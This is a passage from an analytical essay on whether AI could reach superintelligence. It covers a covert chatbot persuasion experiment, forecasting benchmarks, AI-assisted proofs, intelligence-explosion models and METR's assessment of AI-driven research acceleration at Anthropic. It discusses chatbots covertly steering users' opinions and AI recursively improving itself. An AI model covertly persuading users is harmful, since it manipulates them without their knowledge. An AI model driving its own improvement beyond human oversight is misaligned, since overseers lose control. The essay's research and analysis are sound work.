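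The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers had picked the topic because it connects with everyday subjects such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the people with the covert version had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's chatbot, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Even if the whole effect came from that 60 per cent, it would have been only about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them. So the remarks themselves must also have been weak, which isn't surprising when the chatbot could only mention the subject in passing.

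Velez and colleagues think that a company wanting to shift opinion would have to persuade people openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. A more capable chatbot might find more chances to bring up basic income, but it still couldn't make people want to talk about it. AI could therefore be much better than people at persuasion and still change few minds. The experiment covered one low-profile policy and one chatbot per person, so it doesn't settle what would happen if people relied on AI for most of their news or advice.

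### Forecasting world events

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. On the toss of a fair coin, the best expected score is 0.25. A person can already get this by giving heads a probability of 50%, so no AI could improve on it.

Unlike coin tosses, elections become more predictable as a forecaster learns more. Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate a 60 per cent chance of winning and another, who has read the local polls, gives 90 per cent. If 90 per cent is the best estimate the evidence allows, the first forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.18 and the second's is 0.09. How far AI could outperform the best human forecasters therefore depends on how much useful information they miss.

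Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best language model scored 0.101 on a test called ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, while superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with them by July 2026. But the superforecasters had last supplied predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

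Critics also suspect that the models copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. ForecastBench gives the models the current market price for some questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the results for 527 forecasters and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten the market price, and neither had the superforecasters.

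*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still individually beat every program.

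Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has matched humans without clearly surpassing them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion already false or soon to be. For forecasting, that is premature, because matching humans doesn't show whether AI will stall at the human level or pass it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things, treats forecasting as a good test of their position and expects a decisive answer within about two years.

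One reason to expect AI to move ahead of human forecasters is that it can read so much. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people. His examples include a program that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If human forecasters miss much information like this, AI has room to improve on their forecasts.

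AI could make forecasts far more common even if it were no more accurate than human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of superforecasters might need weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The same essay mentions a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. He didn't think it could do so again, because it had already taken the easy money.

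### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

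The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the Anthropic mathematician Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On 20 November he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, without an explanatory paper. Two organisations endorsed it the next day. They maintain Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Lean's mathematical library.

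A proof written in Lean can contain too much code for anyone to check by reading. Lean checks every step against fixed rules, so mathematicians can rely on the proof before they understand it. These checks also help an AI find proofs, because it can try a huge number of ideas and discard the failures without asking a person. Developers can use the same checks in training to reward a model for correct arguments. Some other abilities can't be tested this quickly. An AI's election forecast may take months to check, and its persuasiveness can only be tested by having it talk to people.

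These proofs are good evidence that mathematicians were far from the limit of what can be proved. They are weaker evidence that AI has surpassed people, even in mathematics. A person guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that someone announced a separate proof of a more general version on the same day, without using AI. Successes also get more attention than failures. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) describes a June 2026 test in which the best model solved only six or seven of ten research-level problems. Still, mathematics is a serious field with room to exceed the human level, and speed and patience helped there as they did in chess. Much of programming is similar, because a computer can run the code and check whether it passes the tests.

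### When knowledge isn't what is missing

Other problems persist although people already know a good deal about how to solve them. The philosopher de Villiers-Botha (2025), in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, argues that superintelligence would probably not solve climate change or poverty, despite its promoters' promises. Part of the difficulty is that very many people, companies and governments would have to stop acting in their own short-term interest. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and such a solution may not exist.

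De Villiers-Botha concedes that a superintelligence might discover a cheap and easy fix for climate change. This concession is important because inventions can reduce the need for agreement. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, and many people now buy them to save money, whatever they think about the climate. A machine that invented much better batteries would help in the same way, without having to persuade any government.

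However, nobody can count on such an invention, and de Villiers-Botha mainly argues against the proposal to use more energy on AI now in the hope that superintelligence will repair the damage later. The argument is strong against that proposal, but it is much weaker as a reason to think superintelligence would have little effect of any kind, because causing harm usually takes much less cooperation than ending poverty does.

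### Experiments, materials and institutions

Even a brilliant plan has to wait for the world. Cells take time to grow, as Kelly pointed out, and so do power stations and court cases. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which they devised for programs that only partly benefit from faster hardware:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

How much AI speeds up a project depends on the share of the project's time that people spend thinking and on how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for thinking and six for laboratory work and trials. If AI makes the thinking a thousand times faster, the drug still takes just over six years, which is only 1.7 times as fast. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of a project, as it might in mathematics, the same AI makes the project 91 times as fast.

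Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and regulators authorised it in December. A superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days. Most of the remaining eleven months went on testing and manufacturing.

But vaccines had usually taken around ten years, so the waiting time was not fixed either. Companies overlapped the stages of their trials, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Better planning can shorten the slow steps, for example by choosing more informative experiments or running many at once. Amdahl's law gives the gain from faster thinking alone, so it understates what a better planner could achieve. Some waits would remain, since finding out whether a drug is safe over ten years of use takes ten years unless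 someone discovers an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

Institutions can take longer to adapt than experiments take to run. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, a view that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines in detail. They draw on the history of electricity. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, electricity took 40 years to show productivity gains because owners had to redesign their factories. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues dispute both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress.

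Both sides are partly right, because the delay depends on the work. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electric motors, while a software company can switch to a better model in an afternoon. A hospital takes longer because it has to satisfy regulators and train its staff. Regulations slow down people who follow them, so they offer less protection against a criminal or an AI that ignores them.

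Delays of this kind limit how quickly a superintelligence could change the world, but not how intelligent it could be. They could prevent people from building one only if they held up AI research itself. That research takes place mostly on computers, with no cells to grow or patients to follow, although its experiments need computing power.

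## Whether AI can improve itself up to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If the process is strong enough that progress keeps speeding up, it is called an intelligence explosion. An explosion therefore requires more than recursive self-improvement. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, "positive feedback does not imply runaway growth", because diminishing returns or shortages of computing power, energy or data may limit the process.

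Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. A research note by METR (2026), a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the last definition and says "We are not there yet". In the loosest sense, it has already begun, since language models write much of the code that laboratories use to build the next models.

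### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines, which would design better ones still, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to make.

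Chalmers set out a more careful version in 2010. He calls AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human AI+, and AI that is far more intelligent AI++, which is roughly what other writers call superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

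Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", which allows for events such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers supports the second premise by saying that people will probably be able to extend the method that produces human-level AI, for example by giving it more computing power. A method that could only copy a human brain would be harder to extend.

The third premise assumes that **each gain in ability yields at least a proportional gain in the next system**, and the whole argument depends mainly on this assumption. If it holds, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 25 steps of 10 per cent, the machines are almost eleven times as intelligent as the first designer, on whatever scale makes the percentages meaningful. If instead each percentage gain is half the last (10 per cent, then 5,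 then 2.5), the machines never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the first designer, however many generations they go through.

Chalmers's main evidence for the assumption is that small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, who was only modestly more capable than an average person but helped invent the computer. The example is suggestive, but it compares two people working on a new subject. It doesn't show that someone slightly cleverer than Turing would have made an equally large advance after him. Chalmers himself lists diminishing returns among the obstacles that could stop the process.

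### Reasons to expect smaller and smaller gains

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues mainly that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that chips are approaching physical limits. He also argues that abilities tend to improve slowly as resources increase. In chess, for example, computing power has to grow exponentially for a program's rating to rise linearly. Since an intelligence explosion would be extraordinary, he thinks people who predict one need much stronger evidence than they have given.

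The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Under the rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred times as much. The same program can therefore improve linearly when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by the ratio of scores. Thorstad's evidence about chips is harder to answer because it concerns research effort. But the number of chip researchers grew through hiring, while in an intelligence explosion better AI would supply more research. Progress could speed up even as ideas got harder to find, if the supply of research grew faster than the difficulty.

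François Chollet gave a different set of reasons in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a civilisation, that no human brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself, and that people achieve what they do mostly by using knowledge and tools left by others. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. But in his view scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially.

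The argument about single brains counts against a machine that rewrites itself in isolation. It has less force against thousands of copies of an AI system that share notes and can read almost everything people have published, because they would start with much of what a civilisation provides. Chollet's argument about science would be serious for any self-improving system, because self-improvement must slow down if exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress. However, he judged progress by the importance of discoveries, which nobody knows how to measure, whereas some progress in AI software has been measured. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, a system from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is exponential progress of about 2.5 times a year.

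*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), by the information scientist Sebastian Benthall, argues that an agent cannot become superintelligent through self-modification alone. An agent needs to predict the effects of its actions, and Benthall models this as Bayesian reasoning, in which the agent updates its beliefs on evidence. An agent that already makes the best possible predictions from its data can't improve them by rewriting its program. It needs more data or better hardware. Benthall concludes that policy should focus on who can store and use data.

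He is right that such a limit exists, but the 700-fold saving shows that developers were far from it in 2019, and they might still be. An AI system can also obtain data by running experiments or, as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself. Benthall's point about hardware has held up better, since much of the current disagreement is about whether AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep making progress.

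### A model of the loop

Economists turn the question into one about two rates: how quickly research gets harder, and how quickly AI adds to the supply of research. In a simple version of their model, $A$ is the level of AI software, measured by how much work the same chips can do, and $R$ is all the research effort that has gone into it so far:

$$A = R^{\,r}$$

The exponent $r$ measures the return to research. It is the number of times $A$ doubles when $R$ doubles. Doubling the total research ever done makes the software four times as good if $r$ is 2, but only 1.4 times as good if $r$ is 0.5.

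Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to $A$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto A$$

These two equations determine whether progress speeds up. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one did, but twice as many researchers are now available. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore:

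$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

The table gives the results for three values of $r$, assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

| $r$ | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
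| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |

Progress speeds up when $r$ is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Research gets harder in all three rows, including the one in which progress explodes, so we can't tell which row applies from Thorstad's evidence that chip research needed 18 times as many people. Eighteenfold growth over 43 years means that the number of researchers doubled about every ten years, while the transistor count doubled every two, which implies an $r$ of about 5. If chips could have done the research on chips, and nothing else had been in short supply, progress would have accelerated sharply, according to the model. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom's figures imply an $r$ of only about 0.3.

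An $r$ below 1 doesn't rule out superintelligence either, because progress that is slowing down can still reach that level of ability if it isn't too far away. In the first row of the table, the software becomes 32 times as efficient and continues to improve after that. How long this takes depends heavily on the starting speed. If a huge number of AI researchers completed the first doubling in a month instead of a year, the first five doublings would take 31 months, even though each took twice as long as the one before.

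At the other extreme, if $r$ is 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 41 months, which is absurd. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The model must stop matching reality at some point, but it could fit well until the software had improved enormously.

Ord thinks the generation time would stop it. This is the time it takes to design a system, train it, and put it to work on the next one. Growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. In the last row of the table, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days. If training a new model takes three months, the gains can't come that fast unless the systems can improve one another without new training runs. Growth could still be very fast, because each generation could be a large improvement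 on the last. Ord also shows that progress can speed up indefinitely without heading for infinity at a fixed date, a possibility that the standard equation leaves out.

The model is also about efficiency, and having many cheap human-level researchers isn't the same as having more intelligent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines efficiency as how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks it can do at all. Gains in capability matter most while people still do the tasks that AI can't. Ord calls the efficiency model a lower bound of sorts, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would do so if that brought faster progress.

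### Why computing power could break the loop

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and similar work, and 10 per cent on the final training of its products. An AI system that doubles the number of researchers doesn't double the number of chips, so at some point researchers will have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

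Suppose that research output depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling either one alone raises output by 40 per cent. If only researchers mattered, doubling their number would raise it by 100 per cent. With the chips fixed, the ratio of each doubling time to the last is therefore $2^{1/r - 1/2}$ instead of $2^{1/r - 1}$, and progress speeds up only if $r$ is above 2. With an $r$ of 1.2, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last, whereas it would take 11 per cent less time if research depended on researchers alone.

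If researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other at all, the limit is stricter still. A laboratory that had already planned the best possible use of its chips would gain nothing from more researchers. But better researchers may need fewer experiments, because they can spot bad ideas in advance, test ideas on small models, and stop failed runs early. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far this can go from data on how leading laboratories divided their spending as the prices of labour and computing changed. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which nobody knows. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

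Some improvements also help only at large scale. If new methods help mainly in training runs larger than a laboratory can carry out, AI researchers might produce many excellent ideas that the laboratory can't use on its existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which the useful part of any software improvement can't exceed the size of the training run. Once the software reaches that limit, improving it further doesn't increase the AI's ability.

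Even without a shortage of chips, acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect what they call a growth spurt, because AI will help more with some parts of AI development than others. For example, code that already gets half the theoretical maximum performance out of a chip can improve only twofold. If AI is mainly good at that sort of optimisation, progress will surge and then stall until AI can also help with the harder parts. They also consider it plausible that AI progress will accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, long before it accelerates on other work.

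The number of chips can grow, because better AI earns money that pays for more of them. But this feedback loop is slower than one that involves only software, because it requires building factories and power stations and getting planning permission. Local opposition alone led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the evidence on returns to software research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and thought it quite plausible that $r$ is above 1. In a related model from the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and 0.6 times as long at the top. The evidence is therefore compatible with anything from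 progress that quickly slows down to progress that rapidly accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues revisited the question in September 2026. If growth has been fairly steady, $r$ is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort both grow about threefold a year, so their $r$ is 1, exactly on the boundary, and small changes to the inputs would move it to either side. They cite one estimate that software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, which would make $r$ about 0.8 if research effort still grew threefold. Another estimate, that efficiency grows tenfold a year, would make $r$ about 2.1.

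They then drop the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research, and instead use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. They calculate that progress keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

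To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit. On these figures, AI was speeding up research, but not yet by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

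But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they expect the gain per point to keep increasing. The engineers' estimates may not be the best guide to productivity either. METR's Kwa (2026) instead uses the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. That is a strong assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

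### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research at a leading laboratory. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from mid-August to the end of October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they had access to internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work.

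METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company hasn't released. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure close to 1.3 or 3.

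This caution is well founded. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The drop may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their recorded scores, which would make the later gains look too large, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The tests consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and the newest models score close to full marks on many of them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work.

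The choice of scale matters here too, as it does for chess ratings. Anyone who merges many tests into one index has to decide how much a gain on an easy test counts compared with a gain on a hard one. If the index stretches the upper end of the scale a little, steady progress will look like acceleration. METR's finding would be stronger if several unrelated measures agreed. METR says it saw other evidence, but it couldn't publish most of it.

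METR then guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, although other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

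METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon.

Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of software progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to estimate $r$. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic,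 and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

These facts are reasons for caution, but they don't all point the same way. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have welcomed a report of rapid progress. But METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with the private data and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

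### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

The most dramatic reading came from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger boost to researchers. Her calculation goes as follows:

1. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of 2 to 3.
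2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, researchers' output must rise by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, she guesses that it has reached about 10 times.

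She compares the result to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Her estimate is close to the figure Anthropic's staff give informally, about 12 times, but each step rests on an assumption that could easily be wrong. For example, if computing power matters less than she assumes, a much smaller boost would explain the same doubling.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, and sees nothing in METR's report that would clearly prevent it. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, and governments or laboratories could stop the work. He was less surprised than most because the laboratories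 had been saying much the same for months. Lifland and colleagues also brought their forecasts forward.

AI can speed up research without the gains compounding. If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers suddenly gets AI that can do the work of 9,000 more, its progress jumps whatever the value of $r$. If $r$ is 0.5 and AI no longer increases the supply of research quickly enough, the pace falls back as the easy ideas run out. If $r$ is 2 and computing power isn't a constraint, the pace keeps rising. Someone who could see only the pace of progress would struggle to tell these cases apart in the first few months.

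Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, avoids this problem by dividing the loop into three links and asking what the report shows about each:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** He now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before, because a modest rise in test scores went with a very large rise in the labour available.
- **More labour provides more research overall.** He has changed his mind only slightly. The doubling counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace.
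- **More research produces better AI.** He thinks this link is a bit stronger than he believed, since some of the speed-up apparently came from progress having become easier.

Davidson thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow, which he says "could still go either way". METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months. That is some evidence for an explosion, but METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson also expects fully automated research to make progress much faster, even if the pace then stayed constant. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks an explosion is the wrong thing to focus on.

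Davidson's reading fits the evidence best. The report is good evidence that the loop exists and has become stronger, and that Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9 per cent a point may already be too low for the newest models. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen after several more turns of the loop, when the experiments needed may be larger and the remaining ideas harder.

Other writers, including Ramez Naam in September 2026 and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in November, stressed that each step of progress takes more resources than the one before. Some evidence supports them. OpenAI, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, said that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding by its own models grew 100-fold in six months. If laboratories are getting twice the progress from vastly more effort, the return to research could be falling even as progress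 speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues leave this recent surge in effort out of their estimate of $r$ because they don't know how much of the laboratories' spending it represents.

The work needed for each step rises in every row of the table, including the one where $r$ is 2, so this rise alone doesn't rule out an explosion. The sceptical argument holds only if the work rises faster than AI can add to the supply of research. AI labour also gets cheaper as software improves, so a step that takes ten times as much work needn't cost ten times as much money. But chips, electricity and experiments don't get cheaper at the same rate, and a laboratory that can't pay for the next step won't take it, however many AI researchers have ideas for it.

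Much of this disagreement is about quantities the laboratories could measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With a few years of these figures, outsiders could calculate whether the return to research is above the threshold and whether it is rising. Anthropic's staff can make a better estimate than anyone outside the company, but METR found that even they were very uncertain how to interpret their evidence.

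## What the record of progress and forecasts shows

People who expect superintelligence within a few years mostly extrapolate from measured trends. If AI could do an hour's work last year and can do a week's work now, they see no reason for it to stop at a month's. Some sceptics expect progress to slow because money, electricity or ideas will run short. Others accept the trends but think the tests measure the wrong thing, because a well-defined test question is much easier than an ordinary day's work. Several organisations tested AI on ordinary work in 2026, which has made this second objection easier to check.

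### Time horizons

The trend that forecasters cite most comes from METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's rate of progress. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and security to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

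$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is its 50 per cent time horizon, and $b$ is how sharply its chances fall as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $b$ is 1, the agent's chance of success is 80 per cent on a half-hour task, 50 per cent on a two-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a two-hour task.

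| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update METR published on 20 November 2026 that added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Over the whole period since 2019, it has doubled about every seven months.

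The individual time-horizon estimates are uncertain. By the start of 2026 the best models were failing so few of METR's tasks that small changes in the analysis moved the results a lot. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in March METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people really take. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, since an error that stretches every horizon equally doesn't change the rate of growth. An error that grows with task length would change it, and this is possible because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Nobody outside METR has the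 data to check.

Even if the trend is correct, it covers only certain kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and security, and they have clear instructions and criteria that a computer can check. METR says a two-hour task is better understood as work a new hire could do in two hours than as work someone who knows the project could do in that time. It also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of paid work.

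### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that a computer can't grade, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the original freelancer about eleven hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

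When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

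This is the best evidence that AI is also improving where a computer can't check the answer. The score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, doubling about every 3.2 months, which is close to METR's rate for software. Some of the rise came from better tools, since the Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with stronger agent software. But a client who hires an AI agent gets the tools along with the model, so the improvement is still real.

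At a score of 41.3 per cent, a client would still reject most of the work. The score can double only once more, to 83 per cent, and the projects that remain are probably the hardest. Freelance projects also suit an AI better than most jobs do, because the client writes down what they want and the freelancer needs to know little else about the business.

### Work that depends on judgment

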